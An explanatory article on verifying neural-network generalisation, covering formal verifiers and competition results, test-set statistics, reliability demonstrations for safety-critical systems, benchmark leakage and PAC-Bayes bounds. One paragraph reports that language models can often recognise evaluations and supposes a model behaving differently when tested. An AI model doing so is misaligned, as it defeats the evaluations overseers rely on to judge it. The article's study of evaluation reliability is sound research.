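# Verifying whether a neural network generalises

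## Generalisation and neural network verification

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Engineers choose its general structure, collect example inputs with the desired outputs, and use a training procedure to adjust the parameters until the network reproduces most of those outputs. A network generalises if it also gives correct outputs on inputs outside that collection. This is the main thing users want from a network, because nearly every input it receives in use will be new.

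There are two broad ways to check whether a neural network generalises. Statistical methods treat inputs as random draws and estimate how often the network errs. Formal verification, first developed for hardware and ordinary software, either proves that the network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set or finds a counterexample.

### Error on new inputs

The examples that the training procedure works from make up the training set. Developers usually hold back further labelled examples, the test set, and measure the network's errors on them once training is over. Both sets are samples of something larger. Suppose that inputs arrive at random from some distribution D, and that each input x has a correct output y. The population error of a network N is the probability that it errs on such an input:

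population error = Pr[N(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from D

The generalisation gap is the population error minus the error on the training set. A network that errs on 1% of its training set and on 6% of inputs from D has a gap of five percentage points. For natural data, nobody knows D exactly, so the population error can only be estimated from the test set.

A small generalisation gap does not by itself show that a classifier is accurate. A classifier that picks one of ten equally common classes at random errs on about 90% of both the training set and unseen data, so its gap is close to zero. A lookup table that stores every training example and guesses on other inputs has no training error, so its gap equals its population error.

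In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) name three reasons why a trained network may fail on inputs outside its training data. One is overfitting, where the network has fitted peculiarities of its training examples, as the lookup table does. This raises the population error, which a test set will normally reveal.

Rare failures are harder to detect. If a certain kind of input occurs once in 100,000 draws, the training set may contain no example of it. Failing on every such input adds only 0.001 percentage points to a network's population error, and a test set of 10,000 examples will probably contain none of these inputs. The failure may still matter a great deal to the people it affects.

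The remaining reason is distribution shift, which means that the inputs met in use follow a different distribution from the training inputs. The population error may then be low under the training distribution but high under the new one. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a network for recognising traffic signs that was trained on German photographs. It classified 96.45% of German signs correctly, 88.17% of Belgian ones and 81.50% of Chinese ones, even though the developers had kept only foreign signs that also exist in the German set. Researchers call inputs that the training distribution did not cover out-of-distribution (OOD).

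### Verification queries

Much of the work on verification concerns ReLU networks, which pass their input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer (a neuron) takes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The final layer usually omits the ReLU. Since a ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, the whole network is piecewise linear, which means its graph is made of flat pieces that meet at creases.

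A verification query consists of a precondition P that defines an input region, the network N, and a postcondition Q on the output. The verifier searches for an input x that satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). It returns SAT (satisfiable) along with x if such an input exists, and UNSAT if none does. Users normally set Q to the negation of the property they want, so UNSAT means the property holds for every input in the region, and SAT comes with a counterexample.

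Suppose a network has a single neuron, N(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2), and P is the unit square, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. If we ask whether the output is ever at least 3 on P, the answer is UNSAT, because x1 − x2 cannot exceed 1 and so the output cannot exceed 2. This answer covers all of the infinitely many points in P. If we ask whether the output is ever at least 1.5, the answer is SAT, with (1, 0) as the counterexample, since N(1, 0) = 2.

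Random testing would also have found an output above 1.5, because about 3% of the square produces one. But if the threshold is raised to 1.99, the inputs that reach it fill only about one part in 80,000 of the square, at one corner, and ten thousand random points would most likely miss them. An exact verifier would still return SAT, because the input region has no probabilities attached to it and a single point is enough. The lack of probabilities is a limitation when the aim is to know how often a network errs, since SAT shows that a failure exists but not whether it will ever occur in use.

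### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never gives a wrong answer, and in particular never reports UNSAT when a satisfying input exists. It is complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time and memory. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown".

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of how incompleteness arises. A network takes inputs x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and computes y1 = x1 + x2, y2 = x1 − x2 and z = y1 + y2. The x2 terms cancel, so z equals 2·x1 and lies between −2 and 2. A method that tracks only the range of each value gives y1 and y2 the range −2 to 2, then adds these to get −4 to 4 for z. If the query is whether z ever reaches 3, this method has to return "unknown", although the true answer is UNSAT. The method is still sound,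 because its ranges can be too wide but never too narrow.

A verifier based on a sound algorithm can still give wrong answers if its code has bugs. VNN-COMP, the annual competition between verifiers, therefore includes a set of queries in which the designers planted hard-to-find counterexamples, so the correct answer to each is SAT. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, while NeuralSAT wrongly answered UNSAT on 12 of the queries and CORA on 18. One of the competition's two scoring schemes counted those wrong answers as proofs.

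Rounding is a subtler difficulty, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while a network in use computes with finite precision. The organisers of the 2025 competition found counterexamples that held on one machine and failed on another. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) tightened the rules for checking counterexamples for the following year, but they concede in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the verdict can still vary in cases very close to a boundary.

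### Why exact verification is hard

Deciding such queries exactly for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit this result to the paper on Reluplex, an early verifier. NP-completeness means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but deciding whether one exists is at least as hard as any other problem with easily checked solutions. No known algorithm for an NP-complete problem avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

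The proof uses 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. A ReLU network can encode the whole formula, with one input per variable, set to 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these terms, one per clause, so it reaches 1 only if no clause fails. A second output is needed to rule out inputs such as 0.5. It sums ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) over the variables, and each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive when x is between 0 and 1. The query "is the first output at least 1 while the second is at most 0?" is then SAT exactly when the formula has a solution. A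 verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula too.

Worst cases are not necessarily typical. For example, in 2025 three tools correctly answered all 100 queries in a VNN-COMP set built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

Complete verifiers mostly work by branch and bound. They pick a ReLU and split the problem into two cases, one where its input is at least zero and passes through unchanged, and one where its input is negative and the output is zero. In each case they compute bounds on the network's output, drop the case if the bounds rule out Q, and otherwise split on another ReLU. With n undecided ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases, so the running time depends almost entirely on how early the bounds allow cases to be dropped.

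### Local robustness

Researchers most often check local robustness. For an image x0 with correct class c and a perturbation size ε, the network is locally robust at x0 if it assigns class c to every input within ε of x0. Distance here usually means the largest change to any single pixel value. In the query, P is the small box around x0 and Q is the condition that some other class scores at least as high as c. With ε = 2/255, each colour value can change by at most 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

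Robust accuracy extends this from one image to a distribution. It is the probability that a network classifies an input correctly and keeps that answer under every perturbation up to ε. Verifiers provide certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness. This is a lower bound on the network's robust accuracy on those test images, because a verifier can run out of time before determining whether the network is robust on an image.

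Timeouts can leave a large gap between a network's certified accuracy and the highest possible value of its true robust accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list results for two image classifiers on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with ε = 2/255 and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The first, CNN-7, classified 83.54% of the unperturbed images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 658 timeouts. If the timed-out images are all robust, its true robust accuracy is 72.62%. A wider version of the same network classified 85.37% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, but with 1,433 timeouts its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. The narrower network may therefore not be the more robust of the two, despite its higher certified accuracy.

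### How large the networks are

The networks in VNN-COMP 2025 ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table gives the results that Kaulen and colleagues report for the winner, α,β-CROWN, on five of the 25 sets of queries.

| Networks | Parameters | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance for aircraft) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |
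| CIFAR-100 residual networks (photographs, 100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet residual network (photographs, 200 classes) | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The transformer and CIFAR-100 sets exclude queries that a simple method could prove, and allow 100 seconds for each of the rest. Some VGGNet16 queries, by contrast, let only one pixel vary. A verifier can therefore settle certain narrow queries about a network with 138 million parameters, but this is little evidence that it could verify the network as a whole.

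The 2026 competition was bigger, with 3,618 queries on 553 networks, but VGGNet16 was still the largest network. The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. A larger language model first turns each sentence into numbers for the classifier, and the query does not cover that larger model.

Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the computation across two graphics processors and obtained a complete UNSAT answer for the larger of the CIFAR-100 networks. They also computed bounds for a layer with roughly a billion weights, but only to measure memory use, not to prove a property of it.

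Others accept a weaker guarantee. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, note that exact analysis can become intractable for large networks, and their tool offers a mode that samples inputs and gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. An earlier version with a similar mode took part in VNN-COMP 2025. It returned UNSAT, meaning that no counterexample exists, on 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of the UNSAT results were wrong. These errors probably came from the sampling mode, whose results should not be read as proofs.

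### From generalisation to a query

Every query so far has included a standard of correctness. In the toy example, the output had to stay below a given number. In local robustness, a person has labelled x0 as c, and the query treats c as the correct label for neighbouring inputs too. The claim that a network generalises includes no such standard. To turn it into a query, one would have to define Q as "the output is wrong", but for unlabelled inputs the verifier has no correct answer to compare the output with. A formula could supply the correct answers, but if one existed there would seldom be a reason to train a network. Some researchers instead use the outputs of other networks, either trained separately for comparison or combined in an ensemble. It remains an open question what Q can properly contain when the correct answers are missing, and how much an UNSAT result would then establish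 about whether the network is right.

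## What a test set can establish

Suppose a classifier labels 9,400 of 10,000 test images correctly. Its developers would like to conclude that it will err on about 6% of the images it meets in use. This follows if four conditions hold:

- The test inputs are independent draws from D, the distribution of inputs in use.
- The label on every test input is correct.
- The developers fixed the network before the test, and the test inputs had no influence on it.
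- The average error over D is the quantity that matters.

Under these conditions, probability theory gives a margin of error around the 6%. The margin does not depend on how large the network is or how it works.

### The margin of error

Let p be the population error. For each test input, let Z be 1 if the network errs and 0 if it does not. The measured error p̂ is the average of n such values, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this average can stray from p:

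Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

The proof uses Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches a level L with probability at most m/L. For any s > 0, p̂ exceeds p by at least ε exactly when exp(s·Σ(Z − p)) is at least exp(snε), so it is enough to bound the mean of that exponential. Because the test inputs are independent, the mean is a product of n identical factors, and because Z lies between 0 and 1, each factor is at most exp(s²/8). The probability of such an overestimate is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − snε). Choosing s = 4ε minimises this bound, giving exp(−2nε²). The same argument gives the same bound for underestimates, and adding the two produces the factor of 2.

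Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 0.0136 when n is 10,000. With 95% confidence, the classifier's population error is therefore within 1.4 percentage points of 6%. The 95% means that at most one in twenty randomly drawn test sets would give a measured error further than this from p. Halving the margin takes four times as many test inputs. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for every value of p. For an error near 6%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about ±0.5 points.

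This margin applies to a single network. If the developers test 100 networks on the same images and keep the one with the lowest measured error, that error is probably low partly because the network is good and partly because of luck. To allow for this, they can widen the margin until each of the 100 estimates has at most a 0.05% chance of falling outside it, so that the chance of any of them doing so is at most 5%. The margin is then √(ln 4,000 / 2n), or about ±2.0 points. For a million networks it would be about ±3.0. Developers can also bound p from the training data without a test set, but those bounds also assume independent draws.

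### Very low failure rates

A margin of error of one or two percentage points is too wide for a system that should almost never fail. A test without failures can give a tighter limit. A network with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, approximately 3/n. Ten thousand tests without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%. Showing that the rate is at most one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure, or 4.7 billion if one of them fails.

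Engineers worked through the consequences for ordinary software in the early 1990s. Civil aircraft had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

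*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. One copy under test would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

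Engineers could also try to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, reaching the required failure rate would mean removing 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Having separate teams write three versions of the program and letting the versions vote doesn't avoid the problem either, because showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as the original claim did. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 10¹² runs, or roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour at one run per second. If they don't fail independently, the rate could be as high as about 10⁻² per hour. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson,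 who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior probability for each possible failure rate and updates it on the test results. For an observer with no relevant prior knowledge, the chance that a program will survive another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). This observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the program even odds of surviving another billion.

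Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing falls to 1.3 years. Many neural networks qualify, since developers can run them on stored inputs much faster than new ones would arrive. But the tester must also decide whether each output is right, which often takes longer than running the program. For most networks, a person has to supply a label. At one label per second without a break, three billion labels would take 95 years.

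Littlewood and Strigini returned to this problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They noted that cheaper computing now let engineers simulate very long tests, so confidence depended more on whether the test equipment and the oracle (the mechanism that judges the outputs) could be trusted. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on the other evidence about it.

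### Adding evidence from before the test

The main reply to these arguments is that nobody tests a safety-critical system in complete ignorance of how it was built. For conventional software, engineers may have good reason to think that a program contains no faults at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, turn that confidence into a prediction about failures. Let q be the probability that the program is fault-free, and f its failure rate if it is not. The chance of surviving n independent demands is then

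q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as n grows. If q is 0.99, the program has at least a 99% chance of never failing. Flight tests give some confidence about the second term for the first few months of service with a small fleet. If nothing fails in those months, they support a claim about the next few months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a later version of this approach for self-driving cars, in which each stage of deployment depends on the evidence collected so far.

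The fault-free argument is difficult to apply to a neural network. An image classifier that errs on 6% of its inputs does not have a failure rate of zero, and few developers could justify assigning a high probability to a better classifier never failing.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) requires a weaker kind of prior belief. It starts from a calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by the American research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

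Zhao and colleagues suppose that the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Their only other assumption about the prior is a tiny minimum failure rate, and they calculate the result for the least favourable prior that fits. That prior assigns the remaining 10% of belief to cars only just worse than human drivers, which are the hardest to rule out. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe enough and needs 19 to 1, so the evidence must improve the odds by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. If the initial confidence is 10%, the odds must improve by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles, more than in RAND's calculation. No amount of driving would support a claim that the car is more than a hundred times safer, because nothing in the prior supports that claim.

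The saving therefore comes from the 90%, which needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this justification might come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. This is sensible engineering, but it is evidence about the car as a whole, not about whether its neural networks generalise.

Priors that seem harmless can also make a large difference. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many failure-free runs would justify about 99% confidence that the next 46 runs will succeed. With a uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over all failure rates, the answer was 4,602. When they kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assumed the worst within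 each range, it rose to about 39,000 to 47,000, depending on where they put the boundaries. They conclude that demonstrating very high reliability is often still infeasible, and that where prior evidence helps, it will strongly influence the result.

The simple calculation is still a useful check. Some claims of great safety rest on too little evidence even under the best possible conditions, as a contributor to a system safety mailing list argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* in December 2025.

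### Whether the tests resemble use

Real test inputs are often not independent. Suppose 10,000 test images are frames from 200 video clips, and the network gets either every frame of a clip right or every frame wrong. The test then contains only 200 independent results, and the margin is ±9.6 points instead of ±1.4.

Dependence between tests can be a bigger problem when there are no failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) models a system whose chance of failure depends on whether its previous run failed, and reports that even small departures from independence can significantly change the conclusions. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), further failure-free testing can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence. The likely reason is that a very long run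 of successes also fits the hypothesis that the tests largely repeat one another.

The distribution can also change between the test and use, as it did for the traffic-sign network that was less accurate on Belgian and Chinese signs than on German ones. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles a car needs when it moves to a new city after 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, the old miles count in full and it needs no more. At 99% certainty, the car needs another 19 million miles in the new city. At 80% it needs 170 million, because the assessor's strong prior belief was about the first city and carries over only weakly. Extra clean miles in the first city help only up to a point, because a very good record there suggests that the first city may be the safer one.

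*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes giving evidence from the old setting partial weight, whereas current practice often counts it fully or discards it. Whoever uses this approach still has to justify the weight. Other methods estimate a network's error from unlabelled inputs in the new setting, but they require other assumptions about how the two settings are related.

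A language model may also be able to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was equivalent to ranking an evaluation as more test-like than a sample of real use 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. This does not show that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If a model did, its test score would estimate its error on recognisable tests rather than in ordinary use, and a larger test of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise.

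### Reused and leaked test sets

A test score applies directly only to the network that was tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires that tests supporting a reliability claim use the same version of the software. Retraining a network, even on more data of the same kind, produces a different function, so the old score is at best indirect evidence about the new one.

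Test scores can also influence which networks the developers build. The margin of ±2.0 points for 100 networks applies when the developers list all 100 before testing any. In practice, they usually look at one score before building the next network. Even if they learn only whether each new network beats the best so far, the possible sequences of results over 100 networks could lead them to about 2¹⁰⁰ different networks. A guarantee has to cover all of these, which widens the margin to ±6.0 points.

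That is a worst case, and the best-known check found little sign of it. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had reused for years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images, but the networks that had scored best on the old sets generally scored best on the new ones. If researchers had mostly been fitting the quirks of the old test sets, accuracy should have fallen most for the newest and most highly tuned networks. Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder.

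Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop in ImageNet accuracy to how the new test set was matched to the old one. The matching used noisy estimates of how readily people recognised each image, which made some of the chosen images look easier than they were. Correcting for this left only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. The researchers who built the new set were careful and had the original instructions, but their sample still came from a slightly different distribution.

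Test inputs can leak into the training data, which is a more direct problem and a common one for models trained on text from the internet. If a model has memorised a fifth of the test answers and gets 40% of new problems wrong, its measured error will be 32%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems that uses hidden test cases to check a model's code. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

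### Wrong labels

In the same audit, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had test cases that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved every problem correctly could still have scored as low as 84%.

A bigger test set does not remove the error caused by wrong labels. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the measured error rate can be a percentage point too high or too low, whether the set contains ten thousand inputs or ten million. Claims about very low failure rates are especially sensitive to this. A claim of one failure in a billion would need labels that are wrong less often than that, or someone would have to investigate every apparent failure and also find the real failures hidden by wrong labels. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the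 US National Science Foundation, lists the manual labelling of test data among the main weaknesses of testing. It notes that monitoring a network in use has a related problem, because the correct answers are usually not available then.

### What an average leaves out

A classifier with a population error of 6% could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1% of the inputs. A test set of 10,000 would contain about 100 examples from that group, enough to expose a complete failure if the group were scored separately. But the margin of error on the group's error rate would be ±13.6 points, and reducing it to ±1.4 would take a test set of about a million. A plain error rate also counts all errors equally, though some do far more harm than others. If an opponent is choosing the inputs, the average error over D may have little bearing on how often the classifier errs.

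Networks with the same average score on a test set can behave very differently on other inputs, and the score can't be used to choose between them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. The copies had almost the same accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test set, but their accuracies differed much more on artificially degraded images, such as pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many networks that do equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere.

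Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. From "The dog has barked", a model could learn to move the first auxiliary verb to the front or to move the main verb's auxiliary. Both rules give "Has the dog barked?", so no number of test sentences like this one would distinguish them. The rules give different questions for "The dog that can swim has barked". The first produces "Can the dog that swim has barked?" and the second produces "Has the dog that can swim barked?" Which rule the models learned depended on how complex and varied the training sentences were and, in an intermediate range, also on the random seed.

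### Agreement on every test

Someone who knows the test inputs in advance can easily build two networks that agree on all of them and differ everywhere else. Fresh test inputs prevent this. If two fixed networks agree on 10,000 new draws from D, then by the 3/n rule we can be 95% confident that they disagree on at most 0.03% of D.

But D may not cover the whole input region of interest. Take N₁(x) = ReLU(x) and N₂(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), and suppose that every input from D lies between 0 and 1. The second ReLU in N₂ is zero throughout that range, so the two networks give identical outputs there and no number of tests from D can distinguish them. At x = 3, however, N₁ gives 3 and N₂ gives −1. Even someone who knew about this difference would need a correct answer for some input above 1 to tell which network, if either, was right.

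## Mathematical bounds on the error of a trained network

A network's error on its training set usually underestimates its population error. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the training error, because it requires a network chosen without reference to the examples, and training adjusts the network to do well on them. A generalisation bound corrects for this by adding to the training error an allowance for how freely the training procedure could fit the data. The sum is an upper limit on the population error that holds with a stated probability over the random draw of the training set.

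These bounds are mainly useful for explaining why a network generalises, since a test set normally gives a tighter limit on its error with less work. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) describes held-out data as a measurement after the fact, which offers little insight into why a training method works. A good bound would predict when the method will work.

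### A finite class of networks

Suppose training can only produce one of K networks, and the developers fixed this list before seeing any data. For each network on the list, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most exp(−2nε²) that the population error p exceeds the error p̂ on n training examples by ε or more. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so

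Pr(p − p̂ ≥ ε for some network on the list) ≤ K·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network on the list satisfies

p ≤ p̂ + √((ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The limit holds for all K networks at once, so it holds for whichever one the training procedure picks. The wider margins for developers who test 100 networks on the same images come from the same argument.

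The allowance grows quickly with the size of the network. With 1,000 parameters of 8 bits each, there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible networks and ln K is about 5,545. For 60,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the limit on the gap is 21.5 percentage points. With a million parameters of 32 bits each, the limit is 1,360 points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, since no error rate can exceed 100%. Even for a network that makes no training errors, 60,000 examples give a limit below 100% only if about 173,000 bits (22 kilobytes) are enough to identify any network on the list.

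The union bound can give each network h its own weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of δ·P(h). The total failure probability is still at most δ, and ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln K in the bound. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses weights that favour networks with a short compressed description. A network with a million parameters can then have a useful bound if it compresses to a few kilobytes. The bound holds for any weights that do not depend on the training data, although badly chosen weights make it loose.

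### PAC-Bayes bounds

This argument breaks down when the parameters can be any real numbers, because there are then too many networks to give each one a positive weight. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply instead to a randomised network, which draws its parameters afresh from a probability distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version, which McAllester proved and Maurer tightened. For error rates, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

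E[R(h)] ≤ E[R̂(h)] + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

The symbols have these meanings:

- h is a network drawn from Q, and E is the average over such draws.
- R(h) is the population error of h, and R̂(h) is its error on the n training examples.
- P, the prior, is a distribution over networks that does not depend on the training examples.
- Q, the posterior, is any distribution over networks, and may depend on the training examples.
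- KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks drawn from Q. It measures how far Q has moved from P, in units called nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.
- δ is the permitted probability that the training set is so unrepresentative that the bound fails.

The proof uses the gap g = R(h) − R̂(h). For a fixed network, the average of exp(2ng²) over all possible training sets is at most 2√n. Because P does not depend on the training set, the same bound holds when the average is also taken over networks drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of training sets, the average of exp(2ng²) under P is at most 2√n/δ.

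For any function φ, its average under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(φ) under P. Taking φ = 2ng² shows that the average of 2ng² under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ). The square of the average gap cannot exceed the average of the squared gap, so dividing by 2n and taking the square root gives the bound.

Suppose there are 60,000 training examples, the divergence is 5,000 nats and δ is 0.05. Then ln(2√n/δ) is about 9.2, and the gap is at most √(5,009.2/120,000), or 20.4 percentage points. If the randomised network errs on 3% of the training set, its population error is at most 23.4%. Reducing δ to one in a million raises the limit on the gap only to 20.5 points, because the divergence accounts for almost all of it. A sharper form of the theorem helps when the training error is very low. With no training errors, it would reduce the limit on population error in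 this example from about 20% to 8%.

The bound requires noise in the parameters because the divergence is infinite if P is a continuous distribution and Q puts all its probability on one network. Spreading Q out reduces the divergence but usually raises the training error. A good bound therefore requires a network whose training error stays low when its parameters vary over a fairly large region.

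### The first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, were the first to obtain PAC-Bayes bounds on error that were lower than the error rate of guessing for trained networks with many more parameters than training examples. They trained networks on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST to distinguish 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then replaced each parameter with a normal distribution, initially centred on its trained value, and adjusted the centres and widths to minimise the bound. The prior was centred on the networks' random initial parameters.

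The table gives their bounds next to the errors they measured on test images. Each bound holds with probability 96.5%.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Test error of original network | Test error of randomised network | Bound for randomised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 neurons | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Two of 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| Three of 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
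| Two of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | Vacuous |

The bounds are five to six times the measured errors, but they are still below the 50% error rate of guessing, so they prove that the randomised networks generalise. They don't cover the original networks, which had about half the error rate of the randomised ones.

The last row matters for explaining generalisation. When Dziugaite and Roy replaced the labels with random ones, a network of the same design still reached a training error of 0.7%, although the labels had no pattern to learn. A bound based only on the network's design and training error would have to give nearly the same limit for both sets of labels, so it could not explain why the network generalised well with the real ones. The PAC-Bayes bound separates the two cases because its divergence term was 5,144 nats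 with real labels and 201,131 with random ones.

### Tighter bounds for ordinary networks

Later work reduced the bound for MNIST to about 2.3%, against a test error of 1.4%, but the bound still applied to a randomised network. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures in its comparison of recent methods. Researchers have since concentrated on networks trained in the usual way and used without added noise.

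Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of an ordinary network using a second network, called a surrogate, for which a good bound is easier to obtain. The ordinary network can err only on inputs where the surrogate errs or where the two disagree. Its population error is therefore at most the surrogate's population error plus the probability that they disagree. Estimating this probability requires fresh inputs but no labels.

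Göring and colleagues calculate an upper bound on a trained network's error by adding three rates, each with a margin for sampling error. They divide the network's training data into five parts and train a second network on four of them. On the remaining part, they measure how often a simple classifier errs when it labels each image by the most similar training images, where similarity depends on the second network's last hidden layer. They also measure how often this classifier disagrees with the second network. The third rate is how often the two networks disagree on unlabelled test images.

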